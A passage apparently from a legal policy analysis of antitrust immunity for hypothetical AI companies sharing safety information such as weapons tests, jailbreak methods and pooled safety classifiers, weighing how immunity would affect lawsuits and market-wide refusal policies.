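| Exchange weapons tests on unreleased models | Exempt if they meet the strict test |
| Exchange fraud tests on unreleased models | Ordinary antitrust law |
| Tell one another their launch dates | Ordinary antitrust law |

Alder can now warn others without first deleting the phishing and image results or running a weapons test. Birch can repair the weakness for every subject and ban the romance scammers it finds. Clause 4 remains awkward because weapons tests can still reveal a launch date.

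A good argument against granting such broad immunity is that an exemption changes the outcome of a lawsuit only if the plaintiff would otherwise have won. Most of the exchanges in paragraph 2 are probably lawful already, so in court the immunity would mainly help companies whose exchanges harmed competition.

Shared classifiers are the most likely example. Suppose the three companies serve 90% of the market, pool their policies on political content, and each leave the default settings unchanged. Customers would get the same refusals from all three, even though the companies never agreed to anything. Under ordinary law, a plaintiff could challenge the pooling itself. Under the combined rule, she would have to prove a hidden agreement. Paragraph 5 lets her use the pooling as evidence, but she would still have to prove the rest of her case.

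Immunity would also spare companies some expensive lawsuits over lawful exchanges. Reduced damages would make the threat of those lawsuits less of a deterrent while still leaving companies liable for any harm they cause. Congress could therefore move classifiers and their written policies out of paragraph 1 and treat them the way joint ventures are treated under the research Act. Jailbreak methods, fixes and account warnings would keep full immunity. Alder, Birch and Cedar could still pool their classifier data, but each would have a financial reason to set its own policies and thresholds.
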